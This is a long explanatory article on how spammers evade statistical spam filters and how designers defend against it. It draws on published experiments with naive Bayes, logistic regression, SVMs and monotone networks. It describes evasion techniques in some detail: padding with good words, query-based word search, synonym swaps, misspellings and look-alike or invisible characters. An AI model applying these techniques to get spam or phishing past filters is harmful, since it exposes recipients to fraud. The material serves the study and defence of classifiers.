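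The median run took 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against logistic regression. With only 1,000 random dictionary words to choose from, the attacker needed 31 changes and 23,000 queries against naive Bayes, and 12 changes and 9,000 queries against logistic regression. Adding random words blindly hurts a spammer, but a thousand of them include enough good ones for a spammer who can test them. Even so, this is an inefficient way to send spam, because all those queries disguise only one message. A First-N or Best-N list can be reused on any message until the filter changes.

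### Attacks with a single word

In some later experiments, one added word was enough to get many messages through. In *Adversarial Machine Learning: Perspectives from Adversarial Risk Analysis*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues trained a version of naive Bayes that weights errors by their severity on Spambase, a public dataset of emails. They then added one word to the spam messages, chosen to be common in legitimate mail but not in spam. The average share of spam that got through rose from 0.19 to 0.50 over 100 random splits of the data into training and test messages. The results varied widely between splits, with a standard deviation of 0.25.

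*Marginal Attacks of Generating Adversarial Examples for Spam Filtering* (Gu, Xie and colleagues, 2021) gives three methods for choosing words to add to the end of a message. Adding one word reduced the accuracy of a naive Bayes filter from 93.6% to 55.8%. The messages were text messages, which are short, so the added word may have had less evidence of spam to outweigh than in the Hotmail messages.

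Neither result contradicts Lowd and Meek's estimate of 29 words for naive Bayes. That figure is for a filter with hundreds of thousands of features and an attacker who has to find the words by querying the filter and seeing only its verdicts. It also depends on the average weight of the words in a list, and the shortest lists had 100 words. An attacker who knew the single strongest word would do better than the average.

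### Do the same words work on another filter?

If a list of good words works on many filters, a spammer can develop it on his own filter without querying the real one. The evidence that such lists transfer between filters is mixed. Wittel and Wu sent the same padded messages to CRM114, another open-source filter, and it blocked every one, whether the added words were common or random. Adding more common words raised the median spam score. They suspect that some of the added words happened to form sequences that CRM114 associated with spam. They had also trained CRM114 only on messages it got wrong, unlike SpamBayes, and all the test messages were variations on one short spam, so it is hard to say why the attack failed.

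Gu and colleagues had more success. The messages they had designed to fool naive Bayes also sharply reduced the accuracy of logistic regression, a linear SVM and a decision tree, which sorts text using a series of yes-or-no questions. One added word cut the decision tree's accuracy from 100% to 1.51%. A single word can have that effect if it changes the answer to an early question. However, 100% accuracy before the attack is unusual and may mean the test used messages the tree had been trained on or was already known to classify correctly.

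Words chosen using a simple model can also fool a much more complicated one. Xie, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial examples for Chinese text classification*, used the naive Bayes principle to choose words and added them to the end of Chinese texts. Five words were enough to fool several neural networks almost every time. Hotoğlu and colleagues scored words with one neural filter and used the scores to attack six. Words that are much more common in one class than the other are useful evidence for almost any classifier trained on similar text, so different models are likely to learn many of the same associations. The strength of each association can still differ between models. An attacker using the Reuters list needed 112 words against one of Lowd and Meek's filters and 735 against the other, although both had learned from the same mail.

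## What if the attacker replaces words instead of adding them?

An added-word attack leaves "claim" and "prize" in the message and outweighs them with good words. A substitution attack replaces the incriminating words with others that mean the same thing to the reader. Suppose the spammer writes "pr1ze", with the digit 1 in place of the letter "i". The word is new to the toy filter and gets no weight, so the score drops by 3.00.

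| Message | Score |
|---|---|
| claim prize | 4.61 |
| claim pr1ze | 1.61 |
| c1aim pr1ze | 0 |
| claim pr1ze meeting | −0.69 |

The filter blocks only messages that score above 0, so the spammer can get through by swapping both words, or by swapping one and adding "meeting". Without any swaps, he had to add three words. In general, replacing a word of weight *w* with one of weight *v* lowers the score by *w* − *v*. An unseen word has a weight of 0, so a spammer who uses only unseen words can remove positive weights from the score but can't add negative ones.

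Against SpamBayes, replacing bad words also reduces the number of good words a spammer needs. A message with 20 very bad words needs about 80 good ones to count as legitimate. If the spammer replaces all 20 bad words with unseen ones, five good words are enough, because no bad words remain to offset them. Graham's filter, which uses only the 15 most telling words, is harder to beat this way. When one of the 15 disappears, the next most telling word takes its place, so a spammer with 30 strongly bad words has to replace more than 15 of them before fewer than 15 remain.

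### Synonyms

In *So Far, So Good*, Graham considered several ways of getting spam past a Bayesian filter. He thought only rewriting it in less spammy language was likely to work, but that this would take too much effort. His example was a mortgage advertisement, which can hardly avoid the words "refinance", "lenders" and "mortgage". His filter gave these words spam probabilities of 0.9612, 0.9862 and 0.9995, which correspond to weights of 3.2, 4.3 and 7.6. Spammers would also need new euphemisms, since the filter would have learned the ones earlier mortgage spammers had used.

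Computers can now do much of that work. Josten and Weis (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, point out that language models are cheap and easy to use. In an earlier attempt, described in *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters*, Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues trained SpamAssassin on about 30,000 messages and looked up the spam probability of each word in a spam message. For every word above a cutoff, their program searched WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, for a replacement with a lower spam probability. Other software identified whether the word was a noun or a verb and which of its meanings fit the message.

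They tried this on 100 spam messages from May 2007, after removing all headers except the subject line and correcting misspellings the spammers had already put in. The table shows how many messages each filter failed to recognise as spam.

| Version of the messages | SpamAssassin | DSPAM | Gmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No words replaced | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| Synonyms for words above 80% | 30 | 46 | 22 |
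| Synonyms for words above 60% | 31 | 53 | 23 |
| Synonyms for words above 60%, plus look-alike characters | 32 | 56 | 23 |

The attack more than doubled the number of messages that got past DSPAM, an open-source filter that relies mainly on words. SpamAssassin combines its word score with other checks, and a single blacklisted link could add more than 10 points when 5 were enough to block a message. Its word score alone was much easier to fool. The attack cut the share of messages with the highest possible word score from 30% to 2%.

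The spammer here knew more than a real one would, because he could read word probabilities from a trained filter. But the swaps also worked on DSPAM and, to a lesser extent, on Gmail. Karlberger and colleagues argue that different people's filters learn similar weights because spammers send much the same messages to everyone. Spam vocabulary also changes slowly. In three archives from 2006, an average of about 80 of the 100 most frequent words in one month's spam were also in another month's top 100.

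With the 60% cutoff, the program tried to replace 36 words per message and found no synonym in the thesaurus for 23% of them. Product names such as "Viagra" have none. Some replacements were odd, such as "nexus" for "link" and "locomote" for "go", and in one diet advertisement "weight loss" became "weight passing". Karlberger and colleagues suggest that a spammer could generate many versions and pick the ones that sound natural.

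### Misspellings and look-alike characters

A spammer can misspell any word, including a product name. *An Empirical Analysis of SMS Scam Detection Systems* (2022) lists several ways to do this: putting spaces between the letters, swapping neighbouring letters, or using lookalike characters from another alphabet. A Latin "a" and a Cyrillic "a" look almost identical on a screen but have different codes, so a program that compares words by their codes treats "claim" with a Cyrillic "a" as a new word.

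Spammers do use these tricks. *Exploring Content Concealment in Email* reports 186 real emails whose senders broke up suspicious words with characters the recipient couldn't see. For *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) sent small batches of altered text messages to an Android phone and an iPhone. Invisible and look-alike characters arrived intact on both, but a control character that reverses the order of displayed text did not.

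In the 2007 experiment, look-alike characters added little beyond what synonyms had achieved. They got one more message past SpamAssassin, three more past DSPAM and none past Gmail. The program used them only for words with a spam probability above 95% that had no better synonym, so the experiment didn't test look-alike characters on their own.

A misspelling also stops working once the filter has learned it. If "pr1ze" appears in 5% of spam and 0.1% of legitimate mail, its weight is 3.91, and the spammer would do better to spell the word correctly. To keep evading the filter, he needs a new misspelling, and a short word has a limited number that people can still read.

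Every substitution attack must keep the message readable, but experiments don't always enforce this limit. Hotoğlu and colleagues, for example, include attacks that delete words or replace them with antonyms. An antonym may well fool a filter, but it could also turn an offer of a cheap loan into an offer of an expensive one.

### Putting a price on a swap

Lowd and Meek measure an attacker's effort by counting every word added or removed, so replacing "money" with "cash" counts as two changes, although the reader hardly notices. Li and Vorobeychik (2014) argue in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* that this makes attacks look harder than they are.

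They give each word *i* a group $F_i$ of words that can stand in for it, such as synonyms or misspellings. In the same notation as Lowd and Meek's formula, where $x$ is the message sent and $x^0$ the ideal one, the cost becomes

$$\text{cost}(x)=\sum_i\;\min_{j\in F_i,\;x_j\neq x_j^0} c_i\,|x_j-x_i^0|$$

For each word, the formula takes the smallest penalty among matches with words in its group that the attacker has added or removed. If nothing in the group has changed, the word adds no penalty. Suppose that "money" and "cash" form a group and the ideal message contains only "money". If the attacker replaces "money" with "cash", the missing "money" matches the new "cash", which gives $|x_j-x_i^0|=|1-1|=0$. The extra "cash" matches the missing "money", which gives $|0-0|=0$, so the swap adds no penalty. If the attacker deletes "money" without replacing it, there is no such match and the full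 penalty applies.

There is also a limit to how much the attacker can change a message. If he finds no version within that limit that fools the classifier, he sends the original. Because swaps don't count toward the limit, he can get many more spam messages past the classifier.

The model adds no penalty for making many swaps at once. One misspelled word in an advertisement may do no harm, but thirty would make it look ridiculous. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the paper, asked how many substitutions it would take before the spam stopped working even on gullible people. Li and Vorobeychik replied that the choice of groups and the budget should account for this, but that nobody yet knew how to measure how an email's content affects response rates.

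### Why a short vocabulary helps the attacker

Designers often train a filter on only the most informative words. This makes training faster and reduces overfitting, in which a classifier learns chance patterns in its training data. If "money" and "cash" provide much the same information, a designer may keep one and drop the other.

An attacker can use words left out of the vocabulary as replacements that add nothing to the score. Suppose the toy filter also had the word "award", with a weight of 2.50. Replacing "prize" with "award" would lower the score by only 0.50. If the designer dropped "award" to keep the vocabulary at five words, the same swap would lower the score by 3.00.

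Li and Vorobeychik tested this on email from the Enron corpus, on Ling-spam (spam mixed with messages from a linguistics mailing list) and on a dataset of internet advertisements. They trained classifiers on the features whose frequencies differed most between the two classes, using between 5 and 1,000 features for Enron, up to 500 for Ling-spam and up to 200 for the advertisements. The classifiers were naive Bayes, a linear SVM, an SVM with a curved boundary and a neural network. A simulated attacker altered the spam using a version of Lowd and Meek's algorithm adapted to the new cost function. Its groups consisted of words that differ by at most two letters, so the experiment tested misspellings rather than synonyms.

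Without an attacker, the error rate usually stopped falling after a certain number of features. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, report that the best number of features tended to be higher under attack, whichever cost formula the attacker used. Evasion could also account for most of the remaining errors when there was a lot of spam. Li and Vorobeychik also report that the error rate on the Enron data rose further when the groups allowed three or four letters to change.

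The evidence for a higher best number of features is weaker than the paper suggests. One NeurIPS reviewer saw no shift in most of the plots. Li and Vorobeychik replied that many curves are nearly flat, and that for those they had taken the smallest number of features that reached the minimum error. A small change in a flat curve can change that number a lot. They also said they didn't claim the effect was universal, and that with changes of one or two letters the difference between the two cost formulas was fairly small. The logic of the "award" example holds for any filter that adds up weights, but a designer can't use it to decide how many words to keep.

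### One feature per group

The designer can remove the attacker's gain from swapping equivalent words by giving those words the same weight. In Li and Vorobeychik's equivalence-based classification, the filter has one feature for each group of equivalent words, which is present if any word in the group is present. If the filter counts words, the feature is the total count for the group. For example, a filter that puts "prize", "pr1ze" and "award" in one group gives a message the same score whichever of the three it uses.

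On the Enron data, this simple grouping method often did significantly better than two earlier defences that treat filtering as a game between designer and attacker. It did relatively poorly on Ling-spam, although an ordinary SVM already had a fairly low error rate there. A more elaborate method in the same paper, which chooses the weights by anticipating the attacker's response, beat grouping on all three datasets. It also used more features as the simulated attacker's query budget grew, which gives some further support for keeping a larger vocabulary. The 2018 article develops the more elaborate method and no longer lists grouping among its contributions.

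Grouping works only if the designer knows which words the attacker will treat as equivalent. A spammer who thinks of a synonym or spelling outside the group still gets the full benefit of the swap. The designer can make the groups larger to catch more of these swaps, but then they start to include unrelated words.

"Prize" and "price", for example, differ by one letter. Suppose that "price" occurs in 10% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail, so its weight would be 0 on its own, and that it never occurs in the same message as "prize". A feature that combines the two words occurs in 30% of spam and 11% of legitimate mail, so its weight is 1.00. A legitimate email that mentions a price now scores 1.00, and the filter blocks it unless it contains good words. This defence against swaps also makes the added-word attack easier, because "claim prize" now scores only 2.61 and adding "meeting" and "attached"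 is enough to get it through.

### What people do when they edit spam

All these measures of effort are assumptions about what a spammer would find easy. Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016), in *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, gave the spammer's job to 265 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person did at most two tasks, and together they completed 482.

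In each task, the participant saw one of ten spam or phishing emails and had 20 attempts to rewrite it. The filter, a naive Bayes classifier with a 500-word vocabulary, was about 91% accurate on ordinary data. After each attempt, the participant learned whether the message had got through and, if so, how many points it had scored for staying close to the original. Participants earned $1 to $5, depending on their best score. The points were based on either Lowd and Meek's cost or the group cost, chosen at random, and participants didn't know which. For the group cost, a word's equivalents were its WordNet synonyms and any word that differed from it by one or two characters.

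The filter blocked 77% of attempts, though people got better with practice. They made nearly 48 edits per attempt, about half of them substitutions. Fewer than 3% of all edits replaced a word with a synonym, while over 45% changed one or two characters. Some of those small changes were coincidences, since many unrelated English words differ by only a letter or two. But more than 22% of the two-character substitutions produced something that isn't in the dictionary, which suggests that people were misspelling words on purpose.

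This partly supports the group cost, because people relied heavily on swaps, to which the older formula assigns too high a cost. But it gives little support for using synonyms as the standard example, because participants preferred to change letters even though they could have found synonyms without the software that the 2007 attack needed.

Average scores were about 30 under the group cost and 24 under the older one, on a scale from 10 to 100. Part of that gap exists because one formula penalizes swaps that the other doesn't. Both formulas describe an attacker who changes the message only as much as needed to get it through, and the participants didn't behave much like that. They learned to get past the filter, but their successful messages showed little sign of getting closer to the original with practice. Professional spammers might be more careful, or they might care less about a few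 extra edits than the participants, whose pay depended on them.

In some tasks, the filter gave the wrong verdict at random 10% of the time. With only 20 attempts, this raised the share of blocked messages from 77% to 82% and almost eliminated the advantage of the group cost. Lowd and Meek had doubted that random errors would help much, because an attacker can repeat a query. If the 82% refers to the verdicts that participants saw, an error-free filter would have blocked about 90% of what they wrote. A real email provider could hardly misjudge a tenth of its users' mail just to mislead attackers, so the result mainly shows how easily false feedback misleads people.

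Emails in the experiment were also harder to disguise when the filter had weights for more of their words. In a statistical model of the tasks with random errors, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of an email's words that had weights was associated with roughly double the odds that the filter would block an attempt. Ke and colleagues take this as evidence that cutting the vocabulary helps attackers. But they used the same 500-word vocabulary throughout, so the share varied only because the ten emails were different, and some of those emails may have been harder to disguise for other reasons. A direct test would have people edit the same email against a small vocabulary and a large one.

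## Does spreading the weight over many words help, and what does it cost in readability?

A good word can lower a message's score only by its own weight. In the Hotmail experiments, logistic regression was easier to beat than naive Bayes because a few of its good words were very strong. An obvious remedy is to train a filter that relies on many weaker words instead of a few very strong ones.

Suppose an attacker may change *k* words, adding some and removing others. Each change moves the score by the absolute weight of one word, so for an original message *x* and an altered one *x′*

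$$|\text{score}(x')-\text{score}(x)|\le k\cdot\max_i|w_i|$$

If a message has a margin of *M*, the attacker needs at least *M* / max|*wᵢ*| changes to reach the threshold. If he can only add words, only negative weights help him, so the size of the most negative weight replaces max|*wᵢ*|. In the toy filter, "claim prize" has a margin of 4.61 and "meeting" has a weight of −2.30, so he needs at least two words. He actually needs three, because "attached" and "thanks" are weaker than "meeting".

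Spreading the weight helps when it makes the largest weight smaller relative to the margin, which a filter can do if several words carry the same information. Halving every weight would not help, because it would halve the margins too. Suppose that legitimate mail always contains the same ten words and spam contains none of them. A filter could give one of these words a weight of −1 and ignore the rest, or give each of the ten a weight of −0.1. Both filters lower the score of legitimate mail by 1. A spammer whose message has a margin of 1 needs to add one word to beat the first filter and ten to beat the second.

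### Training against the worst case

Designers already use regularisation, a penalty on large weights like the one in the SVM formula, to reduce overfitting. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) prove in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* that it is also a way of training against an opponent.

Their opponent alters the training messages to make the filter's total hinge loss as large as possible. Let $\delta_i$ be his change to message *i* and $\|\delta_i\|^*$ its size. He has a total budget *c* for all the messages together, and the designer looks for the weights that do best against his worst choice:

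$$\min_{w,b}\;\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|^*\le c}\;\sum_i\max\bigl(0,\;1-y_i(w\cdot(x_i-\delta_i)+b)\bigr)$$

Xu and colleagues show that this problem is equivalent to one without an opponent:

$$\min_{w,b}\;c\,\|w\|+\sum_i\max\bigl(0,\;1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\bigr)$$

When the filter already misclassifies a message, its hinge loss on that message rises by exactly as much as the opponent moves the score in the wrong direction. If he can change at most *c* words in total, each change moves the score by at most the largest weight, so all his changes together add at most *c* times the largest weight to the loss. He can't do more damage by dividing the changes among several messages. The proof assumes that no linear filter classifies every training message correctly, so he always has a misclassified message to change.

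The right penalty therefore depends on how one measures the size of a change.

| Size of a change | Matching penalty | Typical weights |
|---|---|---|
| Total change over all words | Largest absolute weight | Even |
| Straight-line (Euclidean) distance | Euclidean length of the list of weights, as in a standard SVM | Neither especially even nor mostly zero |
| Largest change to any one feature | Sum of the absolute weights | Mostly zero |

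Demontis and colleagues apply this to spam. A spammer wants to change as few words as possible, which corresponds to the top row of the table. When training penalizes only the largest absolute weight, called the infinity norm, it can raise all the others to the same size without increasing the penalty, so many weights tend to end up the same size.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular message will withstand a given number of added words. It assumes an opponent who shares one budget among all the training messages, while a real spammer can pad every message he sends. Xu and colleagues considered giving each message its own budget, but this could multiply the penalty by the number of training messages, and they call it overly conservative. Their opponent can also alter legitimate mail and remove words as easily as add them. An attacker who only adds words can't exploit a large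 positive weight, so a penalty that treats "prize" and "meeting" alike restricts the filter more than necessary. Only the negative weights need a cap against this attacker, and a cap of zero would leave him no good words to add.

Dekel and Shamir (2008), in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, had already argued for capping the largest weight. If one feature in the training data happens to match the label perfectly, a classifier with the standard SVM penalty is likely to put most of its weight on that feature, and it will fail if the feature later goes missing. Dekel and Shamir want classifiers that "hedge their bets as much as possible". The opponent in their main method knows the weights and deletes features from each message, up to a fixed total value. This opponent is more like a spammer who misspells bad words than one who adds good words.

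Training directly against every possible set of deletions is infeasible. With 1,000 words and an opponent who may delete five, each training message has more than eight trillion such sets. Dekel and Shamir replace this problem with one whose size grows only in proportion to the number of messages times the number of words. If every feature has the same value, the smaller problem gives the same answer as the original.

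### Averaging many filters

Designers can also make the weights more even without a new penalty. Kolcz and Teo proposed several methods in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness* (2009). Biggio, Fumera and Roli describe one of them, called averaging, in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments* (2010). The designer trains several linear filters on the same messages, each with a different random subset of the words, then averages their weights. A filter trained without "prize" relies more on weaker clues such as "claim". The average of several linear filters is also a linear filter, so classifying a message takes no longer than with one filter.

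Kolcz and Teo supported the idea with experiments, but warned that more even weights could make a filter less accurate on ordinary mail. Biggio and colleagues tested this on TREC 2007, a public collection of about 75,000 emails. They used the first 20,000 messages for training and the next 20,000 for testing, with a vocabulary of 20,000 words. They tried random subsets of words and also bagging, which trains each filter on a random sample of the messages but keeps the whole vocabulary.

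To measure evenness, they sorted the weights from largest to smallest and calculated the share of the total held by the top *k* words, for every *k*. They then reduced this curve to a number from 0 (one word has all the weight) to 1 (all the weights are equal in size). The table shows their results for averages of 20 filters, each trained on half of the words or on a sample half the size of the training set. The share of spam caught was measured before any attack and averaged over false positive rates from 0 to 10%.

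| Filter | Spam caught | Evenness | Robustness compared with the single filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, single | 99.4% | 0.309 | |
| Logistic regression, random words | 99.6% | 0.341 | Slightly better |
| Logistic regression, bagging | 99.7% | 0.346 | Better |
| SVM, single | 99.3% | 0.233 | |
| SVM, random words | 99.3% | 0.248 | No better |
| SVM, bagging | 99.7% | 0.265 | Better |

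Averaging did not make the filters less accurate here, and bagging made them slightly more accurate. But the weights became only a little more even, and the protection was modest. An attacker who knew all the weights could still cut the share of spam caught to 80% by changing fewer than 20 words per message, against either the single logistic regression filter or an average of ten. Using random subsets of words, the method closest to Kolcz and Teo's, never made the SVM more robust.

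### Penalising the largest weight directly

Demontis and colleagues compared SVMs that differed only in their penalty. They too used TREC 2007, but restricted the vocabulary to the 200 most informative words. The attacker knew all the weights and could add or remove a limited number of words per message.

They measured evenness differently from Biggio and colleagues. For *d* words, their two measures are

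$$E=\frac{\sum_i|w_i|}{d\cdot\max_i|w_i|},\qquad S=\frac{\text{number of weights equal to 0}}{d}$$

*E* is the average absolute weight divided by the largest. It is 1 if all the weights are equal in size and 1/*d* if only one word has any weight. *S* is the filter's sparsity, the share of words it ignores. The toy filter has an *E* of 0.65 but scores 0.79 on Biggio and colleagues' measure of evenness, so one can't compare figures from the two papers.

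The SVM that penalised the largest weight lost accuracy most slowly as the attacker changed more words. The theory predicts this for an attacker limited by the number of words changed. In a separate test on images of handwritten digits, where an attacker can change every pixel slightly, the standard SVM was more secure than the one with even weights. Even weights therefore protect against one kind of attack, the kind that matters for text.

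A filter with even weights uses nearly every word in its vocabulary, which makes it slower and harder to read. As a compromise, Demontis and colleagues propose an "octagonal" penalty, named after the shape it makes when one plots it for two weights:

$$(1-\rho)\sum_i|w_i|+\rho\,\max_i|w_i|$$

The sum pushes the weights of weak words to exactly 0, and the maximum keeps the remaining weights from growing too large. The designer sets *ρ* between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes the classifier more secure but leaves fewer weights at 0. In the tests, the octagonal SVM was reasonably secure and ignored far more words than the SVM with the most even weights.

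In each of five runs, Demontis and colleagues drew 500 spam and 500 legitimate messages and used half of them for training. With so little data, a penalty influences the weights more than it would in a filter trained on hundreds of thousands of messages. They also chose each classifier's settings by a formula that rewarded evenness and sparsity as well as accuracy, so tuning for accuracy alone might give different results.

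The attacker in the spam test could also remove bad words, so the test doesn't show how many good words he would have had to add. A companion test on malicious PDF files is closer to an added-word attack, because the attacker could only add keywords, since removing one can break the file. The SVM with a penalty on the largest weight was again the most secure. But the octagonal SVM was more secure than the standard SVM, even though its weights were less even. Demontis and colleagues explain that *E* takes in all the weights, including those an attacker can't exploit by only adding keywords.

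*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) also tested classifiers on TREC 2007, with 1,000 words. All the classifiers did about equally well without an attack. Two of them had more uniform weights than a standard SVM, and the attacker had to change more words to lower their scores substantially.

### Is evenness the right target?

*Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* casts doubt on evenness of weights as a measure of security. It reports almost no correlation between evenness and the average number of words an attacker had to change, across 200 linear classifiers trained on 200 messages each. Biggio and colleagues had found a fairly clear link between the two.

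Even weights can make a filter easier to fool, as the toy filter shows. If the designer gives "prize" and "claim" a weight of +1 each and the three good words −1 each, *E* rises from 0.65 to 1, the highest possible value. But "claim prize" now scores only 2, and two added words bring it down to the threshold, where three were necessary before. A filter with even weights and a threshold of 0 counts bad words against good ones, so a spam message with only two bad words is easy to disguise. The original filter gave that message a wide margin because "prize" is strong evidence of spam.

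The number of words an attacker needs depends on the margins of his messages as well as on how evenly the weights are spread, which may explain why the two experiments disagree. Biggio and colleagues compared filters that had all learned from the same 20,000 messages, so the margins were probably similar. Classifiers trained on 200 separate small samples could differ much more in their margins, which would hide any effect of evenness.

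A designer can avoid the problem by measuring the number of words directly. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* does this when choosing the vocabulary. The usual method, forward selection, starts with no words and repeatedly adds whichever one improves accuracy the most. The modified version adds the word that maximises

$$G+\lambda S$$

Here *G* is the accuracy without an attack, *S* is now the average minimum number of words an attacker must change in a spam message rather than sparsity, and *λ* sets how much security counts. The program calculates *S* by simulating an attack on every candidate filter.

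The experiment started from 500 words and used 2,500 messages from TREC 2007 for training and 2,500 for testing. Without an attack, filters using the two ways of choosing words caught about the same share of spam at a false positive rate of 1%. Under attack, the modified method did significantly better at every vocabulary size reported, but an attacker could still get past it almost every time by changing up to 20 words.

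Ranking nearly all of 500 words one at a time is also slow, because it means testing about 125,000 vocabularies, each with several rounds of training. The experimenters therefore first cut the vocabulary from more than 20,000 words to 500 by an ordinary method that ignores the attacker. That cut may itself make the filter easier to evade if, as Li and Vorobeychik argue, a small vocabulary gives spammers more replacement words that the filter doesn't know.

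### What people lose when the weights are even

Someone checking a filter can start with the largest weights. In the toy filter, the two strongest words, "prize" and "meeting", account for 55% of the total weight. In a filter with 20,000 equally strong words, no word would stand out as a place to start, and reading 100 of them would cover only 0.5% of the total weight.

Reading a classifier's weights helps a designer find mistakes. For example, the strongest good words in Paul Graham's filter showed that it would count "perl" and "python" as evidence that a stranger's email was legitimate. If the same weight were spread over hundreds of words, each would be too weak for anyone to notice.

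People also use readable weights to make a filter more secure. SpamAssassin adds up the points from several hundred yes-or-no tests, including the output of a text classifier. According to Biggio and colleagues, its developers start with weights from a learning algorithm and then adjust them by hand, because they don't trust the learned weights to withstand attack. Adjusting weights by hand is feasible for a few hundred tests, but hardly for 20,000 words.

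Some checks don't require a person to read the weights. A program can rank the good words in a filter of any size and find the fewest that would get each blocked message through. Single verdicts are also still fairly easy to explain, since an email of 80 words involves at most 80 weights. With even weights, though, the explanation might be that 45 words pointed towards spam and 35 towards legitimate mail, which is accurate but gives a sender whose message was wrongly blocked little idea of what to change.

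The octagonal penalty shortens the list of weighted words without letting any word dominate it. Demontis and colleagues expect sparse weights to be easier to interpret, but they measured only how many weights were zero and did not test whether people understood the filter better. A reader would learn from the list which words matter, but little about which matter most.

### What visible weights give away

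An attacker can use a list of strong words as easily as an auditor can, and then doesn't need to send test messages.

SpamAssassin publishes its default weights, so a spammer can look up how many points each test is worth. This helps him only if he can change the test's result. He can easily add a word, but he can't get his web address off a blacklist by rewriting the message. A designer could therefore allow large weights for features outside the attacker's control and cap only the rest. Dekel and Shamir's method allows a similar distinction, because the designer can give a feature such a high value that deleting it would exceed the simulated opponent's limit.

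A provider may also reveal weights without publishing them, by explaining its verdicts. Suppose the toy filter blocked "claim prize meeting" and showed the sender how many points each word contributed. He would learn that "meeting" is worth −2.30. If a filter gave this breakdown with every verdict, an attacker could put 1,000 candidate words in each message and learn the weights of a 23,000-word dictionary in 23 messages. Without explanations, First-N tests one word per query.

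How much the attacker learns depends on the explanation. If the provider lists only the words that counted towards spam, he learns what to misspell but not what to add. If it also lists the words that counted in the message's favour, he learns which good words to add without having to search for them. But honest senders would find the same details useful, and the provider can't easily tell them from attackers.

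Keeping the weights secret makes attacks harder. Biggio and colleagues simulated less informed attackers by partly or completely scrambling their ranking of the words. An attacker who knew the weights had to change fewer than 20 words to reduce the share of spam caught by logistic regression to 80%, while a less informed one had to change more than 60. But a scrambled ranking is a crude model of a less informed attacker, because real spammers don't guess at random.

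An attacker can do better by training a filter of his own. In *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, the less informed attacker knew which words the filter used but not their weights. He trained a substitute on 500 messages from the same collection, a fifth as many as the real filter had learned from, and used it to choose which words to change. With up to 20 words changed, his messages got past the real filter almost every time. A real spammer would have more trouble getting legitimate mail from the same source.

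If the attacker can also send queries, he doesn't need the designer's data. Lowd and Meek criticised earlier research for assuming that attackers know the classifier perfectly, but their own attacks show how much a patient attacker can learn from the classifier's verdicts alone. When the classifier is secret, he needs time and test messages to learn about it, and the provider has a chance to notice an account that sends thousands of them.

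When a filter's weights are more even, an attacker gains less from learning them. In the Hotmail experiments, testing words instead of guessing them helped the attacker less against naive Bayes, whose good words were closer to equal in strength, than against logistic regression. If all the good words were equally strong, an attacker would gain nothing from knowing their exact weights. He would still need to know which words are good, but he can often guess them by comparing his own spam with ordinary English.

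## Can a classifier be built so that added words never help?

If a classifier has no negative weights, a spammer has no good words to add, so adding words can't get a blocked message through. A designer can ensure this by resetting any negative weight to zero after each training step.

The proof is short. Let $x'$ be the message $x$ with some words added, and let every weight $w_i$ be zero or more. Then

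$$\text{score}(x')=\text{score}(x)+\sum_{i\text{ added}}w_i\;\ge\;\text{score}(x)$$

If $x$ scores above the threshold, so does $x'$. This holds however many words the attacker adds and however much he knows about the filter, so reading the weights or sending test messages doesn't help him.

A classifier is monotone if adding to a message can never lower its spam score. The simplest example is a linear filter with no negative weights, but neural networks can be monotone too. A neural network computes several weighted sums of its inputs, applies a fixed function to each sum, and passes the results to another layer that does the same. Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026) prove in *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* that such a network is monotone if none of its weights is negative and the fixed function never decreases. Adding a word raises some inputs and lowers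 none, so with no negative weights, no sum in the first layer can fall. Because the fixed function never decreases, that layer's results can't fall either. The same is true of each later layer, up to the final score.

Unlike a sum of word weights, a monotone network can, for example, react to "claim" and "prize" together but not to either word alone. But it can't learn that "prize" is harmless when "meeting" is also present.

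The restriction to non-negative weights has to cover every layer. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, tested this on a neural network that detects malicious Android apps. Attackers add harmless code to such apps much as spammers add good words. An attacker who knew the model always got past it when only the last layer had non-negative weights, and never did when all the layers had them. The language model that Cooper and colleagues built has no guarantee that added words never help an attacker, because they left its attention layers unrestricted. Attention combines information from different words using shares that add up to 1, so an added word can reduce the others' shares.

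### When an addition removes something

The guarantee also fails if adding words can lower one of the numbers the classifier uses. For example, if a filter divides its score by the number of words, neutral padding lowers the average. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) warns against using proportions for this reason.

They first ran eight ready-made attacks on Windows malware against classifiers that used a standard set of features, including proportions. A monotone classifier built from decision trees withstood all eight attacks on 73.5% of the programs, and an ordinary one on 75.0%, so the monotone restriction didn't help. When they instead used 40 features that an attacker can't easily lower, such as the number of sections in a program, no attack succeeded against the monotone classifier.

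*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* reports a less obvious case. MalConv, a neural network that reads the raw bytes of a program, fills the space after a short file with a special symbol. Because malicious files were shorter on average, the network had learned to treat this symbol as slight evidence of malware. Adding bytes to a file replaced some of the symbols and removed that evidence, which let 0.6% of malicious files past the non-negative version. A spam filter that reads only the beginning of each message would have a similar weakness, since a spammer could add enough padding at the top to push the sales pitch out of the part it reads.

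### What a filter loses without good words

Suppose a school writes to parents about a prize, mentions a meeting and ends with "thanks". The ordinary toy filter gives this note a score of 3.00 − 2.30 − 1.39 = −0.69 and lets it through. A filter that ignores good words gives it 3.00 and blocks it. Raising the threshold to 3.5 would let the note through, but it would also let through spam that contains "prize" without "claim".

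| Message | Ordinary filter, threshold 0 | No good words, threshold 0 | No good words, threshold 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School note | −0.69, passes | 3.00, blocked | 3.00, passes |
| Spam with "claim" and "prize" | 4.61, blocked | 4.61, blocked | 4.61, blocked |
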